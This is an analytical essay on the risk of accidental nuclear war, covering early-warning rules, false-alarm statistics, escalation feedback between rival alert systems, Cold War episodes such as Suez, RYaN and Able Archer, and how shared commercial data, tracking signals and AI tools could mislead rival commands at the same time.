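A stated level of certainty can hide all of this, because a calculated probability covers only the errors that the system's designers included. When the Greenland radar picked up the rising moon in 1960, the warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Borning. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

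### Tension as a second source

Strategic warning is supposed to change the estimated probability of an attack before any alarm occurs. In the late Cold War, NORAD may have counted it a second time, as if it were a sensor reading. The main source for this is Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American silo missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. His book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* drew on discussions with American and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote his account of NORAD's method, which "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two of these allowed NORAD to report high confidence that an attack was under way.

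In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so one sensor alarm would be enough for high confidence. Blair added that NORAD, worried about sabotage and jamming, would treat the loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack if it presumed that an enemy was responsible. Together, these rules imply that high tension and a failed satellite could have met the standard for high confidence without anyone detecting a missile.

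This is one expert's reading of how NORAD worked, and his phrase "in effect" suggests that he was describing practice more than quoting a written formula. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by a US Navy officer, reports that high confidence required two different kinds of sensor, but it describes peacetime procedure, so both accounts could be right. The released parts of the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed define two-source coverage only in terms of infrared and radar. NORAD may have dropped the older practice, or secret crisis procedures may still contain something like it.

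The practice has some logic. In the worked example, moving from peacetime to crisis multiplies the odds of attack by 1,000, almost exactly as much as a sensor alarm does. Real estimates can give a similar figure. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler take one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate, with each crisis lasting two to four weeks, so the world is in crisis about 0.1 per cent of the time. If every nuclear attack began during such a crisis, being in one would multiply the odds by about 850.

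That holds only for a crisis on the scale of Cuba in 1962. American forces also raised their alert level in October 1973 and on 11 September 2001, and intelligence agencies report worrying signs far more often. If they reported high tension 5 per cent of the time, such a report could multiply the odds by at most 20.

Even in a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, "any two" is a weak test. With the invented numbers, warnings from any two of the three sources put the probability of an attack at only about 9 per cent, yet an officer following the rule would report high confidence that an attack was under way. Warnings from all three raise the probability to 99 per cent.

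The more serious danger is that people count the crisis twice. Suppose NORAD reports high confidence based on a crisis and one satellite alarm. The president, who already fears an attack because of the crisis, assumes "high confidence" means that satellites and radars both indicate an attack. He would then put the chance of an attack at 99 per cent when it should be 9 per cent. To avoid this, NORAD would have to report what the sensors found separately from what intelligence officers expected.

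Russian procedures also seem to change in a crisis. According to Russian specialists quoted by Barrett and colleagues, satellites may then matter less, and radar data alone can be enough to send a missile attack signal. In that case, the radars may apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer. This is a sensible way to compensate for a missing second source, because a stricter test produces fewer false alarms and makes each alarm stronger evidence, but it takes more time.

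### How often false alarms overlap

The worked example doesn't show how often two false alarms would coincide. The mathematician Linn Sennott estimated this in another chapter of *Breakthrough*, using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In this model, false alarms are the customers and the command system is the single clerk who serves them. Two alarms overlap when one arrives before the command system has finished dealing with the last.

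Sennott counted 1,152 missile display conferences about possible threats between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. The average time to resolve one was not public. Reports put the minimum at about one minute, and at least one alarm had lasted six, so Sennott used the midpoint, 3.5 minutes. At that rate, an alarm is unresolved for 504 minutes a year, or about 0.1 per cent of the time. Each of the 144 alarms therefore has about a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving while another is unresolved, which produces one overlap roughly every seven years. Doubling the number of alarms quadruples the number of overlaps, because twice as many alarms arrive and an alarm is unresolved for twice as much of the year.

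The same method estimates how often the two-source rule would fail by chance, with a false radar alarm arriving before officers have resolved a false satellite alarm. If each kind of sensor produced 100 false alarms a year, this would happen about once in 15 years. Sennott assumed that the alarms were independent and noted that overlaps would be more frequent if they clustered.

An overlap could cause confusion, but most probably would not. Marsh objected that Sennott and a co-author had misused the term "false alarm" in earlier work with the same data. Officers called these conferences for many reasons, including real Soviet test launches, and the count had risen partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the criteria for calling one. Two alarms would also have to show missiles with roughly the same origin and destination before anyone took them for the same attack.

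Marsh counted only the six threat assessment conferences of 1978 to 1980, which works out at about one a year. If a president were willing to fire on a warning from a single kind of sensor, a mistaken launch could become possible about once a year. If the president waited for warnings from two kinds, a second false alarm would have to arrive within 27 minutes of the first, because a missile's flight takes 30 minutes and carrying out the launch order takes three. Marsh calculated that such a coincidence would take at least 19,467 years to occur on average.

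Two analysts used NORAD's conference counts from the same period and got intervals of seven years and 19,467 years between overlapping alarms. Both calculations make the number of overlaps proportional to the square of the alarm rate multiplied by the window in which alarms can overlap. Using 144 alarms a year instead of one makes overlaps 20,736 times as frequent. Marsh's longer window reduces that difference by a factor of about eight, and the two differences together explain the whole gap.

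Marsh's definition of a false alarm is better for estimating the risk of launch, but the reassuring result depends entirely on the alarms being independent. If a shared fault made one serious false alarm in five set off a second, an invented figure used in the worked example, the average wait for a double alarm would fall from 19,467 years to five. Independent alarms are so unlikely to coincide that even a very rare shared fault would become the main cause of double alarms.

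### A model of inadvertent war

Sennott and Marsh's estimates cover only the alarms. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) also estimates the chance of a launch, which requires assigning a probability to what leaders would do. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. For a mistaken launch in calm times, a serious false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the president, and the president has to decide to fire. The model multiplies the probabilities of these steps and adds the results for the different routes to a launch.

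Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's warning system works much like the American one and has the same rate of false alarms, which they take from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. Following Blair's account, they count a routine alarm during a crisis as serious if officers cannot resolve it before leaders must decide.

How often an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must decide depends strongly on the missile's flight time. In the model, Russian leaders facing land-based missiles in a crisis most likely have 16 minutes to decide. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, about 1 per cent are still open after that time. American leaders facing submarine-launched missiles most likely have 3.25 minutes, which leaves about 40 per cent of alarms unresolved, and Russian leaders facing the same threat have almost no time.

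Because so many inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. They did this for two cases, one in which leaders might fire on a false alarm at any time and one in which they would do so only during a crisis.

| | Mean probability per year | Median | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken launch possible at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
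| Mistaken launch possible only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first case, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. In the second, it is 5,000 times the bottom.

The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch, since none ever has. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updated on that case, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so the average stayed at one in two. The arithmetic is correct, but these figures mostly reflect how little anyone knows about leaders' behaviour.

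In the model, crises occur about once every 37 years on average, so the crisis-only result of 1 per cent a year implies a mistaken launch in roughly one of every two to five crises. That seems very high, although Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Kennedy later put the chance of war over Cuba, from any cause, at between one in three and one in two.

The historical record does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch is enough to reject, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual probability above about 8 per cent. But if the annual probability were 2 per cent, there would still be an almost even chance of going 37 years without one. The alarm data are also old, because NORAD seems to have released no figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high and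 that the model leaves out many things that could go wrong. They ask readers to give ranges and trends more weight than particular values.

Two of the three later became more cautious. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios and collects 60 historical incidents, but gives no probability because doing so would have required "considerable guesswork". Historians disagree on how close the incidents came to war, and anyone estimating the probability from near misses has to settle that first.

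Hellman defends rough estimates because one that is wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish a serious risk from a tolerable one. He puts the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year, which would make a war more likely than not in the lifetime of a child born today. A tolerable risk would be 1 in 100 million a year. This is a fair argument against assuming that the risk is negligible, but Marsh's figures show that a change of definition can shift an estimate by much more than a factor of ten.

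The models are more useful for finding weak points. Hellman's example is Concorde, which had no fatal crash until 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one failure in ten had punctured a fuel tank. Investigators could have identified the path to the crash without knowing its exact probability.

In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the equivalent weak point is short decision time. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time would reduce it to 0.5 per cent, but that result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a country at lower alert would not fire.

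The model is of little use for studying links between the two warning systems. Barrett and colleagues add the American and Russian risks together as though neither system affected the other, and they treat the chance of a crisis as an input set outside the model. In their calculations, a false alarm in one country therefore cannot put the other's forces on alert or start the crisis that would make the next alarm more dangerous.

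## How one side's alert sets off the other's

In the 1980s, the political scientist Paul Bracken worried most that American and Soviet forces could set off each other's alerts, a danger missed by simply adding the two sides' risks together. He argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that surveillance had in certain respects joined the two forces into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side's satellites and listening posts detected the other's moves almost at once and reported them to commanders. A commander who could not tell what a move meant had to guard against the worst, and the other side then detected that precaution and had to guard against it.

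Bracken also explained why nuclear forces react so strongly to small threats. An ordinary army can lose a unit and fight on, but a single missile submarine near the coast could destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership. Nuclear commanders therefore try to answer every small threat. This makes them depend on immediate warning and reactions planned in advance, which results in tight coupling.

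Bracken thought a single fault in peacetime was very unlikely to start a war, and less likely than 25 years earlier, because the command system had so many checks. He worried about several events happening together while forces were already on alert. Going on alert relaxes some of those checks just as more alarming reports come in. Bracken imagined alerts rising until one side moved its warheads out of storage, attacked submarines off its coast or interfered with satellites. By then each government might see no choice except whether to strike first or second.

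### The comparison with 1914

Bracken's model for this was the outbreak of the First World War. The New York Review of Books gives the details in its review of his 1983 book on nuclear command. In July 1914 Russia considered mobilising its army against Austria alone, which would have pressured Austria without giving Germany a reason to join in. The general in charge of Russian mobilisation was horrified. The plans depended on railway timetables, and a partial mobilisation would have called up too few troops to fight Austria while disrupting any full mobilisation later. The tsar approved full mobilisation. Germany expected to fight Russia and France together and planned to defeat France first by way of Belgium, so a quarrel in the Balkans led to an invasion a thousand miles away.

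Bracken pointed out that nothing malfunctioned in 1914. Each army carried out its plan, and each mobilisation gave the next country a reason to mobilise. He compared the alerts to ratchets, which could move Europe towards war but not back. William Odom, who took NORAD's calls during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, likewise told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that the more he thought about how American forces were organised, "the more it reminded me of 1914".

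The comparison with 1914 has limits. General staffs then assumed that mobilisation meant war, and Germany's plan went straight from mobilisation to attack. An attack is not the automatic next step after a nuclear alert. American forces went on alert in 1962, 1973 and 2001 and stood down each time. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea also has less to lose by waiting than a country in 1914 whose enemy was mobilising faster. Historians still disagree about how far governments entered the First World War by accident and how far some of them chose it.

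The nuclear case is worse in that it would unfold faster. The plans of 1914 took two or three days to unfold, and the review put the nuclear equivalent at perhaps 20 minutes.

### When a disturbance grows and when it dies out

Some simple arithmetic shows what separates a ratchet from a passing scare. Suppose side A raises its alert by *a* times any change it sees in side B's alert, and B raises its own by *b* times any change it sees in A's. Something then startles A into a first step of size 1. It could be an exercise, or a computer fault like NORAD's. B answers with a step of *b*, and A answers that with a step of *ab*. Every further round multiplies A's step by *ab* again, so that:

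size of A's step after *n* rounds = (*ab*)ⁿ

If *ab* is greater than 1, the steps grow. If it is less than 1, they shrink.

If side A answers every step with one 20 per cent larger (*a* = 1.2) and side B answers with one 10 per cent smaller (*b* = 0.9), then *ab* is 1.08 and the steps double in about nine rounds. If *b* is 0.8 and *a* is unchanged, *ab* is 0.96 and the steps shrink. B can stabilise the pair by itself if it keeps *b* below about 0.83 (1 ÷ 1.2).

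| | *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.9 | *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| A's step after 9 rounds | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| A's step after 20 rounds | 4.7 | 0.44 |
| Total of all A's steps, if nobody stands down | no limit | 25 |

The bottom row shows that a loop can be stable and still dangerous. When each step in alert level is only 4 per cent smaller than the last, the steps add up to 25 times the original disturbance. Real forces would probably reach their highest alert level before the total got that high. A loop is harmless only if *ab* is well below the threshold. If *ab* were 0.5, the total would be only twice the original disturbance.

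Reacting faster does not change the threshold, because the formula does not include the length of a round, but it does shorten the time anyone has to step in. The steps in the first example double every nine rounds, which takes nine days if a round lasts a day, an hour and a half if it lasts ten minutes, and nine minutes if it lasts one minute. Suppose leaders need an hour to meet, find out what is happening and order restraint. They can stop the first reply if a round lasts a day, but if it lasts a minute, 60 rounds have already passed and the formula gives a step about 100 times the first, far beyond any real scale of alert. Trading programs that react to each other's prices can complete a round in a fraction of a second.

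In practice, speed might also raise *a* and *b*, since an officer with less time to check a report has more reason to assume the worst. That is a separate effect, and better training or sensors could offset it.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any pair of countries, and they are unlikely to be constant. Bracken thought that reactions would strengthen once an alert had passed a certain level. Suppose that *ab* is 0.5 in calm conditions but 1.2 once A's alert has risen by 3 units. A shock of 1 unit raises A's alert by a total of 2 units as the reactions die out. A shock of 2 units raises it by 3 after one round, and each later increase is larger than the last. The two forces could absorb hundreds of small alarms and still be unstable in a crisis, so a good peacetime record is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

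### Two stable systems that are unstable together

Boris Raushenbakh, a Soviet specialist in control theory, reached a similar conclusion in a chapter of the collection edited by Gromyko and Hellman. Control theory is the mathematics of systems that adjust themselves, such as autopilots. Raushenbakh imagined two rival battle-management systems, A and B, run by computers and armed with space weapons. To isolate the problem, he assumed that the hardware never failed and the software had no errors.

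Each system responds in proportion to the number of danger signs it detects in the other:

| Danger signs seen at the same time | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Switch on extra tracking systems |
| 2 | Begin slow preparations for action |
| 3 | Intermediate readiness |
| 4 | Full readiness |
| 5 | Non-nuclear attack, such as destroying some satellites |
| 6 | Nuclear war |

Suppose side A's system raises its alert level when it detects signs that side B is preparing to attack, and lowers it when the signs disappear. Tested alone, the system looks safe. If a minor malfunction on B's side resembles preparation for an attack, A goes up one level, then returns to normal after B's engineers fix the fault.

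That test assumes B cannot see what A is doing. In Raushenbakh's example, both sides watch each other, and a chance event in space looks to A like a single danger sign. A switches on extra tracking. B detects this and takes a precaution of its own, so A now sees two danger signs and raises its alert level. B sees A's new preparations and raises its level too. Control theorists call this positive feedback, and in the example it ends in nuclear war even though both systems are working perfectly. Even if the original event passes, each side still has the other's preparations to react to.

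The danger comes from how the two systems interact, so better engineering on one side cannot remove it. Each side's programmers have to guess how the other system behaves, and secrecy guarantees that some of their guesses are wrong. They also can't test the systems together before both sides deploy them, so the first real test comes in the first crisis.

Raushenbakh thought that programming the computer to ignore minor signs and respond only to clear evidence of an attack, which he called all-or-nothing control, would not solve the problem. Programmers would still have to decide, years in advance, what the computer should do when the evidence was unclear. Suppose an attack normally produces five known signs and the computer detects three or four. The missing ones may mean that there is no attack, that the enemy is hiding something, or that the programmers misunderstood the enemy's system.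 An enemy might also fake signs to confuse the computer.

Raushenbakh's example proves that two stable systems can be unstable together, but it doesn't show that real ones are. He assumed that each side would see the other's every response and count it as a new sign of danger. If B cannot detect A's extra tracking, or regards it as normal, the escalation stops there. He also assumed that events would move too fast for political leaders to intervene. That may have been reasonable for the space weapons he had in mind, some of which would act in a fraction of a second, but people still decided when American and Soviet forces went on alert.

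### Suez, 1956: four reports in one night

Bracken's earliest case comes from November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Hungary was in revolt against Soviet control. On 5 November Moscow sent London and Paris a strong warning and proposed to Washington that American and Soviet forces act together in Suez. That night the Americans received four more reports.

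| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey, with the Turkish air force on alert | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | The aircraft had a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

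Only Soviet MiGs could reach a Canberra at its normal height, so the second and third reports seemed to support each other. The fleet mattered because the Soviet navy would need to leave the Black Sea before a war. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the events "might trigger off all the NATO operations plan", which then meant all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

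Bracken blamed the mistake on coincidence, because officials who received four alarming reports in one night assumed that the reports were connected. He expected this to happen more often as warning systems covered more of the world, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose intelligence officers watch 100 separate things, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking alarming on an ordinary night. Four or more will look alarming together on about seven nights a year. If the officers watch 300 things, this will happen on about 130 nights. Officers who don't adjust for how many things they watch will often mistake coincidences for connected events.

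Suez is a better example of misread coincidence than of a feedback loop, though it shows how one could start. The Turkish air force went on alert because of swans, and the Americans then included that alert in their assessment of the situation. But Bracken gives no evidence that Soviet forces reacted to any American precaution that night, and the White House's response is not fully known.

### Two submarines, 1978

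In April 1978 each side reacted to the other's moves. Two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, where they could have hit bomber bases, command posts or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with its network of underwater microphones. Strategic Air Command then raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other airfields. According to Bracken, the aim was to "let the Soviets know that we know". Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected the change almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual patrol areas farther out in the Atlantic.

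This supports the first half of Bracken's argument, because each side seems to have detected the other's moves and acted on them quickly. It counts against the second half, because the American alert led the Soviet navy to back off, which makes *b* negative in the formula. A negative response counteracts the disturbance and calms both sides, as long as neither overcorrects. Close surveillance helped here, since the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to see the bombers move.

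Bracken replied that 1978 was a quiet year and the Soviet submarines were the only threat. Soviet observers could see that American submarines in port were not preparing to leave, so the bomber movement looked limited. In a crisis, the same dispersal might have suggested that the bombers were getting ready to attack. This is plausible, but the episode can't confirm it. It is also unclear why the Soviet submarines withdrew, and they may have been leaving anyway.

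### RYaN and the demand for bad news

The best-documented Soviet attempt to read American intentions was RYaN, a programme that looked for strategic warning of an American attack. Its name came from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In a historical study, the CIA (1997) dated the start of the Soviet intelligence alert to 1981. The study found that genuine fear explained the alert better than disinformation, the explanation some Western observers had given in dismissing it.

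The name RYaN has been used for two kinds of analysis. One was a computer model of what Soviet analysts called the correlation of forces, or the overall balance of power. According to information American intelligence obtained later in the 1980s, the KGB began using this model in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves, and about 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date.

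The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortable at 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The score measured relative strength, and it indicated danger only on the assumption that the United States might attack if it were far enough ahead. A slowing Soviet economy could therefore push the score towards the danger line even if Washington had done nothing threatening. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results every month, but it is unclear how much they influenced its members. There is no evidence that anyone tied the score to military plans.

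The other kind of analysis relied on people looking for signs of war preparation. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, preserved in the files of the East German security service, the Stasi. The catalogue grouped the indicators as political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Agents were to monitor the White House car park, sudden moves by officials' families, and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives. An earlier list, from 1983, included blood bank stocks.

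In 1986 East German foreign intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, "albeit in varying degrees". Fischer found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted them, or had a rule for how many it would take to predict an attack. With 292 indicators, several would look alarming on many ordinary days, as in the Suez calculation. The catalogue also treated defensive measures as suspicious. Agents inside NATO had supplied details of its crisis procedures, which were designed to warn of a Soviet attack, but the KGB and the East Germans declared that NATO could also use them to prepare its own attack.

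According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, Moscow required its officers abroad to send alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters was then "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more". By October 1983 the KGB wanted a report every two weeks, according to *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024). This feedback loop is inside a single intelligence service and can run without any change in the other side's behavior. It could also make the loop between the two countries less stable, because a routine American move would reach Moscow as a series of worrying reports and provoke a stronger reaction, making *b* larger in the formula.

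There is also evidence that officials in the system discounted the reports. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered the programme a waste of time. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said it produced regular statements that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, said the Kremlin should not rely on computer systems devised by scientists. Gordievsky may well have been right about the pressure on officers in London, but that doesn't show how leaders in Moscow interpreted the reports.

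Colom Piella thinks the computer model and the indicators probably belonged to separate systems. Gordievsky had said the model was at the Ministry of Defence, while RYaN's computers were at the KGB. On this account, Gordievsky confused the two systems and American analysts repeated his error. The German files cannot settle whether this is right. If it is, the often-repeated story of a computer counting down to nuclear war combines a real calculation of national power with a separate effort to spot signs of attack.

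### Able Archer, November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then West Germany, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. That year's exercise used a new format for nuclear release messages and simulated raising the alert through every level. It followed a larger exercise in which the United States flew at least 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence.

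Relations were already very poor. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence had also noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between London and Washington. As at Suez, these signs had innocent explanations. The security followed a bombing that had killed American marines in Beirut, and the messages concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

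Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. The air force in East Germany stopped routine flights and put some aircraft on 30 minutes' readiness, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. According to American documents released in 2021, one Soviet air commander ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky also reported that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent a telegram about a nonexistent alert at American bases. The telegram implied that one possible explanation for the alert was the countdown to a first strike.

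Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the strongest version of the story, in which RYaN convinced Soviet leaders that the exercise was cover for an attack and they came close to striking first. He found that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Colom Piella agrees that the programme was not in operation before 1984, and adds that nobody has been able to verify Gordievsky's telegram. According to the German files, the KGB created its division for the programme only in July 1984, and East German collection did not begin in earnest until 1985.

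"Not operational" does not rule out alarming reports from abroad. In February 1983, KGB offices abroad had received instructions to look for signs of attack, so officers could send such reports before Moscow had a working centre to process them. Jones points out that several indicators in the KGB's catalogue, including large troop flights and changes in communications, match what happened during Able Archer. But the catalogue dates from November 1984, and its compilers may have added some of those indicators because of the exercise.

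The evidence about Soviet leaders mostly supports the sceptics. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who launched RYaN as head of the KGB and led the country by 1983, told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Miles reads this as a sign that Andropov thought American leaders understood the risks. The available Politburo records don't mention Able Archer, though others remain secret. An American government review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet Union had been genuinely worried, but its writers did not have access to the East European archives that Miles later used.

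Colom Piella accepts that the military movements happened and that nobody has explained them satisfactorily, but argues that RYaN did not cause them. Most likely, commanders took precautions against an exercise they thought might conceal an attack, while the top leadership did not expect an attack. That would still be an example of Bracken's mechanism, at a lower level of command.

Soviet air units raised their alert, but American forces did not raise theirs in response, so only half of the loop occurred. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and recommended against raising American readiness, which set *a* to zero in the formula. The 1990 review called his decision fortunate but ill-informed, because he did not know how worried the Soviet Union might be. The Soviet alert was over by 11 November. Able Archer therefore can't show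 whether a matching American alert would have led to further Soviet steps, and historians who disagree about how close it came to war are partly disagreeing about how the Soviet Union would have responded to such an alert.

### More than two sides

In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, Bracken (2019) extends his earlier argument beyond the two superpowers. He counts nine nuclear-armed states and at least eighteen countries that play some part in nuclear command or closely related systems. He thinks their linked behaviour needs to be studied as a system in its own right, and concedes that nobody yet knows how that system behaves.

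The formula suggests that alerts are more likely to escalate when more countries react to one another. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each raise their alert by 0.6 times the total change they see in the other two. Any two of them alone would be stable, since a full round of reactions would shrink a step to 0.36 of its size. With all three reacting, each new set of steps is 20 per cent larger in total than the last. The threshold above which alerts keep growing falls from a reaction of 1 with two countries to 0.5 with three, and it would be 0.125 if all nine nuclear-armed countries watched one another equally closely. They don't, and some pairs hardly react to each other at all. Even so, a strength of reaction that was safe between the United States and Russia may be too high once China is also involved.

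Bracken also says that information now arrives faster and from more kinds of sources than in the 1980s, and that algorithms and machine learning produce much of it. He warns that political leaders cannot easily see how these systems work, though they may have to act on the results.

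## Sensors, data and AI models that rivals have in common

Two rival commands can make errors at the same time if both rely on the same satellite images, tracking signals or AI model and that source is wrong. Unlike the escalating alerts that Bracken described, this can happen without either side observing or communicating with the other. It is a common-cause failure, like the shared fault that sets off both a satellite and a radar, except that the two systems belong to rivals.

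Sharing a source can make it much more likely that two rival commands misread the same crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each command seriously misreads one crisis in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same crisis about once in 10,000 crises. If half of each side's mistakes come from a shared source that misleads both at once, the rate rises to about one in 200.

It is also more dangerous for both commands to be wrong at once than for only one, because each can check its warnings against the other's behaviour. A command that wrongly thinks a war is starting can see that its rival's bombers are still parked and its rival's submarines are still in port. If both commands make the mistake, each sees the other preparing for war and takes that as confirmation.

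The danger is limited because every navy knows where its own ships are. A false report about American ships might mislead China but would hardly mislead the United States. A shared source can mislead both sides when the error concerns something neither controls, such as an explosion in a third country, or when it misreports where both sides' forces are. A shared AI model that exaggerates threats could also mislead both, since each would overestimate the threat from the other.

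### Commercial images and tracking signals

In early 2026, as American forces gathered for the war against Iran, detailed accounts of their movements spread on Chinese and Western social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes the private Chinese companies that produced these accounts by using AI to analyse open data. MizarVision, a five-year-old firm in Hangzhou, combines satellite images with the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. It published the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and followed two American aircraft carriers to the region. Jing'an Technology, also in Hangzhou, said it had located more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements within days.

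The companies' advertising may overstate what they can do. Jing'an released what it called a recording of radio communication between two B-2 stealth bombers, then deleted it, and American officials doubt that the company could intercept such signals. MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". Analysts say the operation surprised Beijing, so either the claim is exaggerated or the Chinese state made little use of what the company knew.

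Washington imposed sanctions on the companies in May. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses MizarVision of publishing images of American military activity, and two other Chinese companies of supplying or collecting images for Iran. According to The Star's *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* (2026), MizarVision had been posting such material for two years and responded to the sanctions by publishing a recruitment advertisement.

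Some of the images in MizarVision's posts appear to come from Western companies, including Vantor in the United States and Airbus in Europe. Vantor says it sells no images to Chinese entities. A person in China's defence industry told the Inquirer that MizarVision analyses publicly available Western images but has no real-time access to American satellites. The US Navy also relies on Vantor. *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy gave the company a contract for AI that identifies ships trying to hide. The US Navy and MizarVision, a Chinese firm certified to supply the Chinese military, may therefore both use Vantor's images. No public evidence connects either use to nuclear early warning.

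### How a false signal could reach both sides

Large ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio so that they can avoid collisions. Receivers on shore pick up the broadcasts and feed them to public websites, and commercial data services copy the data from those sites.

Invented positions can enter this chain quite easily. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* begins with sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic. Shore receivers had supposedly picked up their signals, although these receivers usually reach about 60 miles. Someone running simulated races online had sent the positions to a public site, where they appeared beside real traffic.

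The same analysts then found false tracks of warships. In February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that they weren't. The analysts identified a pattern in the false messages, searched for it worldwide, and found it in tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels from August 2020 to July 2021. They compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images of the same places at the same times, and found no ship at the reported positions.

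Many of the tracks looked like provocations. Eleven warships from NATO and allied countries seemed to enter Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, and two Russian warships seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. If analysts in Russia and a NATO country had trusted the same feed, each could have thought the other side was intruding. Global Fishing Watch could not establish who made the tracks or how the tracks got into the data.

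Interference with satellite navigation can corrupt the signals before ships send them, because ships broadcast the position that their navigation receivers give them. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) follows a tanker called the Skipper. For 33 minutes, outside interference made ships' positions jump into a circling pattern at an Iranian oil terminal. A few hours later, the Skipper's operators apparently began faking its position. An analyst could mistake the earlier interference for deliberate concealment.

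Once a false position is in one public feed, several companies may copy it, and AI tools may combine their products with images and news reports. Analysts on both sides could then receive several reports that seem independent but all come from the same record. An attacker might also corrupt the data deliberately. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, examined this danger through interviews and a tabletop exercise. They warn that it could paralyse decision-makers or cause inadvertent escalation, in which steps not meant to escalate a conflict do so anyway. The Chinese military is probably also concerned that foreign agencies could use AI to produce convincing fakes that mislead its analysts, according to *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American intelligence company Recorded Future.

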